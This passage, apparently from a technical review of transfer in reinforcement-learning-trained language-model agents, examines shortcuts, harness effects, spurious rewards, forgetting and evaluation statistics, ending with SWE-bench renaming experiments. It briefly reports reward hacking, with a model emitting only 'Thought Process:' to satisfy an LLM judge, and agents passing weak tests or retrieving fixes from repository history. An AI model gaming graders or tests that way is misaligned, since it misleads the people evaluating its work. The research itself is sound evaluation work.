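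Some of their own results are hard to reconcile with this diagnosis. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same lists, but its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. In ALFWorld, its score fell from 13.2 to 4.5, while the larger model's score rose slightly. Neither environment supplies a list at every turn, so a general dependence on lists should have hurt both models in both environments.

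The fall in WebShop is probably not due to chance. The larger model scored 38.3 in WebShop after training in TextCraft alone, but 23.0 after training in TextCraft and then BabyAI. Something in BabyAI training harms this model's performance in WebShop, even if the lists are not the cause.

A Stanford student project tested the diagnosis by training two copies of the 3-billion-parameter model in BabyAI. One copy received the list at every turn, and the other received only a few fixed examples of valid commands. The two copies improved almost equally in BabyAI, from 27.3% to 32.1% and 32.3%. Both scored 1.3% in ALFWorld, the same as the untrained model.

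The students then removed the list from BabyAI. The copy that had trained with it still scored 27.3%, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model under the same conditions. Adding a similar list to ALFWorld did not help either copy. The lists therefore did not explain the lack of transfer in this experiment.

This is only modest evidence against the diagnosis. The students used 80 ALFWorld games, so a score of 1.3% is one success and could hardly fall further. They trained each copy once, and their gain in BabyAI was about 5 points, compared with about 25 for the same model in the original study. They did not test the larger model or WebShop, so they did not reproduce the failure that the diagnosis is meant to explain.

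In one of their ALFWorld games, the agent had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato instead and got stuck repeating useless commands with it. The students suggest that BabyAI had taught the agent to act on the nearest plausible object. But the untrained model did just as badly in ALFWorld overall, so it may have had this habit before the BabyAI training.

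The obvious next experiment is to train the 7-billion-parameter model in BabyAI with and without the list, then test both versions in WebShop. If only the version trained with the list fails, Xi and colleagues are right about the cause.

### Why a box-pushing puzzle did less damage than a household

Liu and colleagues studied which properties of a training environment affect an agent's performance in other environments. They used an 8-billion-parameter model and four environments: ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory whose tasks resemble harder versions of ALFWorld's household tasks. Because the model could do almost nothing in SciWorld, they first used supervised fine-tuning on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained a separate copy in each environment by reinforcement learning, and ran every experiment with three random seeds.

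| Trained in | Average observation (characters) | Average episode (turns) | Gain in training environment | Average change in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

All twelve held-out scores were lower than those of the prepared model, so the paper's claim that Sokoban gives better generalization than ALFWorld means only that training in Sokoban lowered scores less. In SciWorld, for example, the score fell from 18.0% to 13.0% after training in Sokoban and to 10.0% after training in ALFWorld. This is still surprising, because ALFWorld's household has much more in common with SciWorld's laboratory than Sokoban's abstract puzzles do.

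Liu and colleagues explain the difference with two properties. State richness is the amount of information the agent must process each turn, which they measure by observation length. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long series of actions, which they measure by average episode length. Sokoban and SciWorld are fairly high on both measures. ALFWorld has short observations, and WebShop requires less planning.

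Four environments are too few to establish this, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative. The measure of planning is also crude because it counts every failed episode as 50 turns, so an average of 42 to 44 mostly reflects how often the model failed. Another possible explanation is that ALFWorld's commands are similar enough to SciWorld's for the agent to misuse them there, whereas commands for pushing a box are unlikely to be confused with those for operating laboratory equipment. Counting the commands that SciWorld rejects would help test this.

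The size of an agent's gain in its training environment does not fully explain how much it loses elsewhere. Training on ALFWorld produced both the largest gain and the largest average loss, so a simpler explanation would be that the more a model learns in one environment, the more it forgets in others. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had gained 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent. It still ranked ahead of the ALFWorld agent in the other environments.

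They also tested state richness directly by adding irrelevant detail, such as a blue wall in a household description, to the observations in about half of the training episodes. The task, actions and reward stayed the same. The added detail raised the combined held-out score, in relative terms, by 7.0% for agents trained in ALFWorld, 33.4% for WebShop and 5.7% for Sokoban. Eight of the nine held-out scores were still below those of the prepared model. The exception was the WebShop-trained agent's score in ALFWorld, which was 25.8%, compared with 21.9% before training.

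This is better evidence than the comparison of four environments because only the descriptions changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant detail forces the agent to look for the information it needs and makes it less reliant on patterns specific to one environment. To test whether the method prevents shortcuts, researchers could plant a known cue in the training tasks and check whether the added detail weakens its effect. One detail that Liu and colleagues suggest adding to the household is a monitor showing a random WebShop page, but an agent trained that way would no longer be entirely new to WebShop.

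The supervised preparation had a large effect on what the model forgot. Training in Sokoban reduced the WebShop score from 34.4% to 15.0% without this preparation, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with it. In Sokoban, the one environment that the preparation left out, the prepared model lost between 2 and 5 points after training elsewhere, while the unprepared model improved slightly. Practising in an environment seems to protect a model's ability there but harm abilities it has not practised.

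Letting the model reason step by step during training also helped preserve its performance in other environments, even though it did not always raise the score in the training environment. A developer who looked only at the training score might turn this reasoning off to save computation and not notice that the model did worse in other environments.

### One card game with different harnesses

All these environments differ in both their rules and their harnesses. *Playing with Fire*, a 2026 study of the cooperative card game Hanabi, changed only the harness. Hanabi players can see one another's cards but not their own, so they have to infer their own from hints. The study's three harnesses differed in how much of the game's state they showed the model and how much it had to work out for itself.

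A model with 4 billion parameters made large gains at Hanabi in the harnesses it trained with, which supplied a lot of information, but it failed in a held-out harness that required basic knowledge of the game. Further training in one harness could also make it worse in another it had already trained in. A model with 120 billion parameters, which played Hanabi better before training, improved in every held-out harness after similar training.

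The small model had apparently learned to use the information it was given, but not enough about Hanabi to manage without it. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on how well the model had learned the task before reinforcement learning. This is plausible, but the two models also differ greatly in size. Teaching the small model Hanabi before repeating the same training would separate the two explanations.

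The study also found that training can make a model easier to teach even when the model at first fails in a new environment. The researchers built 10,000 exercises in working out what each player knows. The small model almost never solved them at first, and the skill it gained from training on them did not carry over to other harnesses. But on difficult logic problems unrelated to Hanabi, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 15% to 37%, and further Hanabi training raised that share to 61%. When the researchers then trained the model to track the game and judge moves together, it reached the same reward as the original model in about half as many steps.

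### Gains outside a simulated company

The most favourable results come from larger models and more varied tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained an agent in a simulated company that sells computer parts. The agent answers customers using 23 tools and a database of more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products. A language model judges each response against criteria written by experts, and the reward is the share of criteria met.

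The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks. Its success rate on 150 new tasks from the same company rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on four benchmarks it had not trained on.

| Outside benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service ($\tau^2$-Bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| Long tasks in 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
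| Several tool calls at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| Single tool calls (BFCL Simple) | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

The average gain on outside benchmarks was nearly half the gain in Corecraft, a far better ratio than in the experiments with five small environments. The retail benchmark is close to the training task, but Toolathlon includes very different jobs, such as grading coursework and managing servers. Toolathlon also checks results by running them, so the agent could not have gained there just by learning what Corecraft's judge rewards. The agent solved 19 of Toolathlon's 108 tasks in all three test runs, up from 10.

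The results support the claim by Mehta and colleagues that the model learned general skills, but not that it learned these "rather than environment-specific shortcuts". An agent can learn both at the same time, and the outside benchmarks would not reveal a shortcut that only affects computer-parts customers. After training, the agent used more turns in Toolathlon, an average of 33.2 compared with 27.9 before. Greater persistence may account for some of the gain there, but it cannot explain better results on a benchmark that requires the right tool calls in one turn.

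The researchers credit the varied tasks, expert criteria and realistic workflows, but they did not train a comparison model in a simpler or less realistic environment. Liu and colleagues found that realism did not explain which of their environments worked best. Surge AI, the company behind Corecraft, also sells training environments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that good ones are worth paying for. Its measurements may be accurate, but an independent comparison would be valuable.

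### Puzzles with hidden rules

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated training from testing more carefully in *WITNESS*. In their puzzles, the agent draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal. Each game has hidden rules about which paths are accepted, which the agent must discover from rejected attempts. The researchers trained models on 22 games, used another 8 to choose which saved version to report, and kept 17 games with different rules private for the final test.

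They also tried to make shortcuts ineffective. Their software rejected 97% of candidate levels because random play could solve them or they had too many solutions. It also removed levels that simple strategies could solve without using the rule. An agent trained on the remaining levels had less to gain from a habit such as always taking the shortest path.

After training, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 122 of the 1,700 levels in the private test, up from 67. Its main score, which covers the first five levels of each game, rose from 2.1 to 5.4. This score compares the number of actions the agent took with the number people needed. An agent about as efficient as people would score around 100, so the gain is small. The untrained model scored 6.4 on the same games with extended reasoning turned on and a higher limit on the length of its replies.

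Ning and colleagues also gave the model a written description of the rules and, for comparison, general advice of the same length. Before training, the rules barely helped: the model scored 10.1 on the eight selection games with the rules and 9.1 with the advice. After ten rounds of training, it scored 47.7 with the rules and 20.2 with the advice. This suggests that training made the model much better at carrying out rules it already knew. Its ability to discover rules may also have improved, but less clearly.

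Some of the improvement may also come from learning the interface, since every game uses the same board format, controls and harness. But that cannot explain the trained model's gains outside the games, where it improved by an average of 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 6.2) on four benchmarks of reasoning about hidden rules. The clearest gains were 4.8 points in decoding invented ciphers and 2.3 points in choosing experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses. The gains in discovering physical laws and in testing its own hypotheses were less certain.

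A model with 9 billion parameters did not improve in training or on the eight selection games. By contrast, the small Hanabi model learned a lot in its training environment but could not use what it learned in other environments.

### What separates the gains from the losses

Similarity between the training and test environments explains part of the pattern. Search skills carried over from SearchQA to WebShop, and training on customer service in one shop helped in another. But surface similarity does not reliably predict transfer, since training in ALFWorld hurt performance in SciWorld even though the two look similar. Transfer seems to depend more on whether both environments reward the same behaviour, such as searching for key details or checking a result before moving on.

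How well a model transfers also depends on its starting ability, though size alone does not explain the differences. In the five-environment study, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models had almost the same average gain in environments they were not trained on. A larger model may transfer better mainly when it already knows enough about the new task to benefit from a general improvement, such as better planning. The Hanabi results and the improvement of the very large Corecraft model both fit this idea.

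A model's earlier training determines how much it can gain or lose from further training. Xi and colleagues started from general-purpose models, which could improve in almost any environment by learning to give commands and read the results. Liu and colleagues used a model that had already been trained in several of the test environments, so it had more to forget. This may be why average held-out scores rose slightly in the first study and fell in the second.

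*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows how large the gains can be when a task is new to the model. The researchers trained a model to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's actions, a task it had not been specifically trained on before. The training data came only from command-line terminals. The model's score rose by 14.2 points on terminals, 11.8 on search, 11.5 on software engineering and 5.0 on other tool calls. The researchers attribute the gains to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. However, the gains in the other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may only have learned what kind of prediction the task required. The model also only predicts responses, and an agent that acts on those predictions might not improve as much.

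Variety in training probably helps as well. Corecraft has many kinds of task, and the puzzle games have many rules, so a habit that suits only one task or rule earns less reward. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains a model on sequences of tasks and reports preliminary improvements in domains outside training. But the studies with more varied training also used different models, rewards and tests, and no one has isolated the effect of variety.

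A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same number of tasks, drawn from one environment for some copies and from twenty for others. All the copies would then be tested in the same unfamiliar environments. Half of the copies in each group could train with a planted cue. Comparing their behaviour with and without the cue would show whether variety discourages shortcuts or just teaches the model more skills that are useful elsewhere.

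## Other reasons an agent's score changes in a new environment

Nobody has yet explained why training in BabyAI lowered one model's score in WebShop. The agent may have come to depend on lists of valid actions, which would be a shortcut. It may also have learned the wrong command format or forgotten something useful about shopping. Any of these would lower the score, so telling them apart takes further experiments. The most thorough experiments so far concern the interface.

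### Knowing the task but not the interface

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by distillation, in which a small model imitates a larger one's successful attempts. One of their benchmarks was the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where an agent carries out a user's requests by calling functions, for example to manage files. They ran it in several harnesses, which offer the same functions and differ mainly in how the agent must write a call. One uses the model's built-in tool-calling format, another a JSON object and another a line of Python-style code. After distillation in only the built-in format, the model's score in the JSON harness fell from 33.5% to 0.1%, although the tasks were the same.

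The model might have lost its knowledge of the tasks or its ability to write JSON calls. To tell these apart, the researchers invented harness rehearsal, in which the model practices using a harness while being told what to do. One instruction is to list the files in a folder, take the first name that doesn't begin with a dot, and create a new file whose name contains it. The model has to make the first call and read the result, but it doesn't have to plan. The environment and the grader stay the same, and the researchers train only on rehearsals that pass.

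They then compared four versions of the model in a target harness. One had no further training, one learned the tasks through other harnesses, one only rehearsed in the target harness, and one did both.

| Benchmark and target harness | No training | Task training through other harnesses | Rehearsal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn, built-in tool calls | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% |
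| MedAgentBench, command line | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% |
| Reasoning Gym, command line | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% |

Each kind of training lowered the model's BFCL score when used alone. If their effects had simply added up, the combined score would have been below zero, but it was 14 points higher than the untrained model's. The task training had taught the model something useful, but the model could not apply it in the target harness because it did not reliably use that harness's interface. In the low-scoring runs, about 40% of its turns contained a call written as ordinary text in one of the other formats. Rehearsal cut this to about 1%.

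Over four training runs, the average BFCL score was 12.8% with task training alone, 31.1% with rehearsal alone and 56.8% with the two combined. The harm from task training alone varied, with its score reaching 26.0% in one run, but the combination scored highest in every run.

Several checks support the explanation. Repeating the task training until it matched the combined training in size did not help. Rehearsing in the JSON harness instead of the target harness gave 13.5%, less than the 23.6% from task training alone in that comparison. In Reasoning Gym, rehearsal consisted of copying a given answer into a file, which teaches nothing about solving puzzles. On the six MedAgentBench task types that never appeared in rehearsal, task training alone scored 8.5%, rehearsal alone 9.1% and the two combined 42.2%.

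Combining rehearsal with task training does not always help. When the target on MedAgentBench was the built-in tool-calling harness, the agent scored 39.6% with rehearsal alone and 36.6% with both. Rehearsal also does not fix every interface problem. After rehearsal in the command-line harness, human reviewers still blamed the interface for most of the MedAgentBench failures they sampled.

### Reinforcement learning through one harness

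Lee and colleagues also trained the original model with GRPO through MedAgentBench's own harness and tested it in three others.

| Harness | Before | After | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench's own (used in training) | 36.1% | 59.8% | |
| Command line | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Built-in tool calls | 24.3% | 25.1% | 0.03 |
| XML tags | 50.1% | 57.2% | 0.30 |

Distillation often lowered scores in the other harnesses. Reinforcement learning did not, but it barely raised them in two of those harnesses. The gain with XML tags is uncertain because each of those scores has a margin of error of about 11 points. The patients and questions were the same in every harness, but a researcher who tested only the command line would see a gain of 24 points in training and none on the command line, and might suspect a shortcut in how the agent reasons about patients.

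The agent may have learned mainly to operate one harness, or it may have learned more about the medical tasks but been unable to use that knowledge in the other harnesses. The rehearsal experiments used distillation, so they don't show which explanation is right for reinforcement learning.

One model had already learned three harnesses by distillation before it was trained with GRPO through the command line alone. Its score with built-in tool calls then rose from 56.4% to 66.9%. Gains seem to carry over better when the agent can already operate the other harness, but this model also began with more knowledge of the tasks. A direct test would take the agent from the table, rehearse it in the command-line harness, and compare it with a copy of the original model that had rehearsed without GRPO training. If the GRPO-trained agent did much better, reinforcement learning must have taught it something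 about the tasks.

An easier control is to keep the tasks fixed and change only the harness, as the Hanabi study did. Counting rejected commands also helps, but it would miss an agent that writes valid commands and then submits its answer in the wrong place.

### What the base model already knew

Reinforcement learning can raise a score by bringing out something the base model already had. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often did not improve models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2.

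Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so their effects should cancel out over many attempts. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change the policy. If the limit is a 20% increase in a word's probability, a word at 50% can rise only to 60% in one update. For a word at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. Clipping would then favour whatever the model already tended to write. Qwen2.5-Math often wrote its solutions as code without running it, and its answers were more often right when it did so. Training with random rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%.

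Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the Qwen model had seen the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the exact remaining text 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in its training data. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

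Some of the reported gains may not have required training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported much lower scores for the untrained models than other evaluations had. Better prompts and more careful answer extraction might have produced the same improvement. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this. But scores from different evaluations are hard to compare, so a fair test would use the same corrected set-up for the models before and after training.

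Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed both main explanations, clipping and contamination, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their experiments on the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and results often improved without it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, but gave no similar gain to a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test. They argue that strong models benefit because fewer of their attempts are wrong, so random rewards reinforce fewer mistakes. These results are good evidence that contamination alone doesn't produce the effect, but weaker evidence that the effect can occur without contamination, because the Llama model's base model and teacher also showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

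Later work found gains on problems that the models could not have memorized. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two snapshots of OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from early in the next stage, which used more carefully chosen data. Both trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. On attempts written by the later snapshot, that snapshot gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since both received the same accidental rewards for mistakes, the difference must come from the snapshots.

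Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. One snapshot's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, so it doesn't show how much a typical run improves. Still, a model can apparently improve at mathematics without seeing a valid question or receiving a meaningful reward.

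Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the cause of these gains is still unresolved. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so a peculiarity of Qwen could affect many of the field's results. Most of this work concerns single questions, and agents that act over many turns might behave differently.

Leaked test answers can make a narrow agent look general, for instance when a coding agent's training data included the test repositories. Memorization can also have the opposite effect. If the base model has memorized answers from the training regime only, reinforcement learning may produce a large held-in gain and no held-out gain, which is the same pattern a shortcut would produce.

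The main control is to repeat the experiment with base models from several families. Gupta and Joshi also recommend benchmarks newer than the model, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends training a comparison copy on uninformative rewards. If a copy trained on random rewards gains nearly as much in the held-out regime, the real rewards added little that the test can detect.

### Forgetting unrelated skills

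Training can also overwrite skills unrelated to the suspected shortcut, which may be why ALFWorld training lowered a WebShop score. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually causes less of this forgetting than imitation does, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for both Llama and Qwen models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that the amount of forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour on the new task has moved from the base model's.

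Long training can cause forgetting even when the set of tasks never changes. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) attributes this to the agent learning from its own attempts, which change as its policy changes and can gradually shift away from what it used to do well. Replay, which mixes earlier experience back into training, reduced the forgetting.

Average scores can hide this kind of damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models learned from their own most common answers instead of an answer key. Across three models, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Average accuracy still held steady or rose, presumably because the models became more consistent on the problems they could still solve. Comparing the agent with its base model task by task would reveal such losses.

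Testing skills that the suspected shortcut could not affect also helps distinguish forgetting from a shortcut. If a household agent has become worse at arithmetic and general knowledge as well as at finding apples, forgetting is a likely cause. If it fails only when the apple is outside the fridge, a shortcut is more likely.

### Unequal difficulty

A low transfer ratio may only mean that the base model had little room for improvement in the new regime. The ratio can also understate transfer to a harder regime, for example when training multiplies an agent's odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by four everywhere.

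| Regime | Before | After | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 80% | 30 points | |
| Harder held-out regime | 5% | 17% | 12 points | 0.41 |
| Easier held-out regime | 90% | 97% | 7 points | 0.24 |

This agent's transfer is complete when measured by its odds, but both ratios suggest that most of its improvement did not transfer. Real training need not multiply the odds equally in both environments. The example shows only that the amount of transfer depends on the scale used to measure it, so a low ratio by itself is weak evidence of a shortcut.

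One way to rule out added difficulty is to use easier variants, such as the modified Atari games. Another is to train a second agent in the held-out regime. Its score is a useful reference but not an upper limit, because an agent trained elsewhere can score higher. In MedAgentBench's command-line harness, direct distillation reached 25.3% on average, while task training through other harnesses plus rehearsal reached 40.5%.

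### A shortcut that works in both regimes

Most of the confounds so far make a sound agent look bad, but an agent that relies on a shortcut can also score well if the shortcut still works in the held-out environment. For example, an agent that treats any night-time test as a sign of illness would do equally well at a second hospital where staff also order those tests only when they are already worried.

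The same problem can arise when training and testing share a grader. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with another language model as its judge. The judge tended to accept responses that opened like an explanation, and eventually about 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". This is reward hacking, since the fault was in the reward. The model would have scored highly even on entirely new questions if the same judge had graded its answers.

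Researchers can reduce this risk by listing what the two regimes have in common, including the grader, the data source and the people who wrote the tasks. They can then change the held-out regime so that each suspicious regularity no longer holds, and score a sample of answers with an independent grader.

### Agents that are supposed to be specialists

An agent that does well only in its training environment may be working as intended, as with a household agent built for one family. Designers can state this intended scope in advance. They can also test whether specializing helps by training a second agent on a wider range of environments and comparing the two in the environment where the specialist trained.

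In Lee and colleagues' results, specialization brought no clear advantage on either of two benchmarks. On BFCL, run in the built-in tool-calling format, a model distilled only through that format scored 53.8%, while one distilled through three harnesses scored 60.2%. On the hard version of Reasoning Gym, the command-line specialist scored 40.2% and the broader model 39.5%.

However, the broader models had more training examples. When each model had 108 examples on MedAgentBench, the specialist in the benchmark's own harness scored 47.3% in that harness. A broad model scored 43.8% with randomly chosen examples and 54.5% with examples chosen to cover as many tasks as possible. All three scores have margins of error of roughly 9 to 12 points. Specialization may still help in other domains, especially where the best action differs between environments.

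### Choosing the version that did best on the test

Using a held-out regime for model selection can inflate the reported score by several points. Suppose a team saves ten versions of an agent, and each would succeed on exactly half of all possible tasks in the held-out regime. If the team tests each version on a sample of 100 tasks, each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If these errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will average about 57.7%, nearly 8 points above the true success rate. Successive versions of one agent usually resemble each other, which often makes the bias smaller, but a team may also try dozens of settings, which can make it larger.

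Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years ago. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ways of choosing a model that has to work on an unfamiliar kind of data. Researchers can compare models on a held-out part of the training data, or leave out one training domain at a time and see which settings work best on it. Many had instead chosen the model that did best on data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not consider this a valid benchmark, and when they reported such results for comparison, they allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test domain.

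In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour helps to predict the answer in training but misleads the model in the test. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains from special training methods disappeared when researchers could not use the test environment to choose a model. Access to the test environment had let them select models that ignored colour.

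The clinical study uses a separate environment for selection, and Ning and colleagues did the same with their puzzle games. The team should not use the final regime until it has finalized the agent, the harness and the pass mark. If the team changes the agent after seeing the result, it needs another regime for the next test.

### Why the number of regimes matters

A test with 1,000 episodes can contain much less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose researchers test an agent and its base model on 200 episodes in each of five held-out regimes, and the changes in score are +14, +11, 0, −4 and +9 points, an average gain of 6.

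If the researchers treat all the episodes as independent and the success rates are near 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.4 points, so the gain looks real. But episodes in one regime share their rules, interface and quirks, so an agent that happens to suit that regime will do better in all 200 of its episodes. Treating each regime as one observation gives an interval from −3.5 to 15.5 points, so the agent might not improve in a typical new regime.

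With $K$ regimes and $n$ episodes in each, the standard error of the average gain is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}}$$

where $\tau$ is how much the true gain varies between regimes and $\sigma$ measures the noise from individual episodes. More episodes shrink only the second term. In this example $\tau$ is about 5.8 points, so even unlimited episodes in the same five regimes would leave a margin of about 7 points on either side. Spreading the original 1,000 episodes over 20 regimes would give a margin of about 5.4 points, compared with 9.5 for five regimes. With only one held-out regime, researchers cannot estimate $\tau$ at all.

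The right sampling unit depends on the claim being tested. The patients are the relevant sample if a hospital group wants to know only whether an agent works in its own five hospitals, but the group needs to treat the hospitals as the sample if it wants to know whether the agent will work in a sixth.

Smaller clusters occur within a single benchmark. AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps, has 168 test tasks, which are three variants each of 56 scenarios. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling scenarios instead of tasks. Results from repeated attempts at one task can also be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of automatic graders in which errors on eight attempts at the same question had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, eight attempts provide about as much information about the grader's error rate as 1.7 independent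 ones.

### What brief retraining can reveal

A low score in a new environment does not show whether the agent lacks an ability or has it but fails to use it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes the same point about seemingly lost knowledge, which a different prompt or a little retraining can sometimes restore. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's score on one task fell sharply after it learned a second. The researchers retrained the model on half of the first task's data and tested it on material outside that half. The score recovered to nearly 100% when they did this within the first 150 steps of the second task, and to 96% when they did it at the end. If the model had lost the knowledge, the score should have stayed near zero.

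When a test covers separate facts, quick recovery during retraining suggests that the model already knew them, because learning one fact does not reveal another. But practice on a few household tasks can teach an agent a general skill such as searching, so its quick recovery might be new learning. Giving the base model the same retraining helps distinguish the two. If the trained agent reaches a score of 80% after 20 episodes and the base model needs 500, the agent probably brought something useful from its original training.

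The speed of an agent's recovery during retraining doesn't establish whether it had been using a shortcut. An agent that went to the fridge out of habit may recover quickly because it drops the habit after finding a few empty fridges. Slow recovery could come from either a stubborn habit or a missing skill. Rehearsal is a clearer test of the interface's effect, because it gives the agent practice with the commands and little help with the task. Any retraining should come after the main test.

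| Confound | Possible false conclusion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar interface | The agent learned nothing general about the task | Run the same tasks through a familiar harness, or rehearse the agent in the new one |
| Base model's memory | Training taught a general skill, or only a narrow one | Use several families of base model, new test tasks and a copy trained on random rewards |
| Forgetting | The agent relied on a cue | Test unrelated skills and compare individual tasks with the base model |
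| Ability present but unused | The agent cannot do the task | Briefly retrain the agent and the base model; faster recovery by the agent suggests useful prior learning but does not rule out a shortcut |
| Unequal difficulty | The skill did not transfer | Report all four scores, try easier variants and train another agent in the new regime |
| Shortcut works in both regimes | The agent reasons soundly | Break the cue within the new regime and use an independent grader |
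| Appropriate specialization | The agent learned a shortcut | State its job in advance and compare it with a broader agent in its home regime |
| Repeated selection | The chosen agent generalizes well | Select in one regime and run the final test in another |
| Few regimes | The average gain will hold elsewhere | Test more regimes and calculate the uncertainty across them |

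## Coding agents and unfamiliar codebases

Software suits these controls because two programs can look completely different and still do the same thing. Researchers can rename everything in a codebase, run its tests to confirm that it behaves as before, and see whether a coding agent can still work in it. Most have done this with finished models that had been through several kinds of training, so their results show more about what agents rely on than about which stage of training caused that reliance.

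### What a repository task involves

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. In a repository task, an agent receives an issue, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature, and a copy of the repository from before the developers addressed the issue. The agent looks through the files, edits some of them and submits the changes as a patch.

The best-known collection, SWE-bench, uses real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Hidden tests grade the agent's patch, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, which guards against patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of the tasks,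 which software engineers screened for faults.

An agent can sometimes earn that credit without working out what is wrong with the code. The projects are public, so the model may remember the fix, or at least which file contained it. It may know a project's conventions well enough to guess where the bug is. It may have habits that suit one harness's search and editing tools, or write patches that pass the tests without fully resolving the issue. If the copy of the repository includes later history, the agent can look up the fix there. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports altering the test environment of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to prevent this.

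An agent moved to a new codebase can no longer rely on remembered fixes or project conventions. Habits tied to the harness will still work if the harness stays the same, and patches fitted to weak tests will still pass if the new tests are equally weak.

### Renaming everything in a repository

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made four kinds of changes to how repositories look without changing what the programs do.

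The first rewrites the issue. One language model paraphrases and reorders the text, another checks that no requirement was lost, and an engineer reviews the result.

The second renames the project's own files, functions, classes and variables. The software splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently. For example, `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and "Query" also becomes "Ledger" in the project's other names. Names from Python or outside libraries stay the same. A translator shows the agent the new names and converts its commands back to the old ones before running them, so the files themselves do not change.

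The third change shuffles the order of functions and classes within a file, except where one has to come before another. The fourth uses a language model to rewrite the code around the bug so that it is written differently but behaves the same, including the bug. To save computation, the researchers applied these two changes only to files or passages that the developers' fix had modified.

Rewriting code could accidentally break the project or fix the bug, so the researchers ran the project's tests after the third and fourth changes. They kept a version only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers also inspected 100 random examples of each kind of change and confirmed that the task was the same and the agent had equivalent information.

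The researchers tested four models through a simple harness called mini-swe-agent, and averaged the results over three altered versions of each task.

| Model | Original repositories | All four changes | Drop (points) | Drop from renaming alone | Actions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 | 20 → 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 | 11 → 20 |
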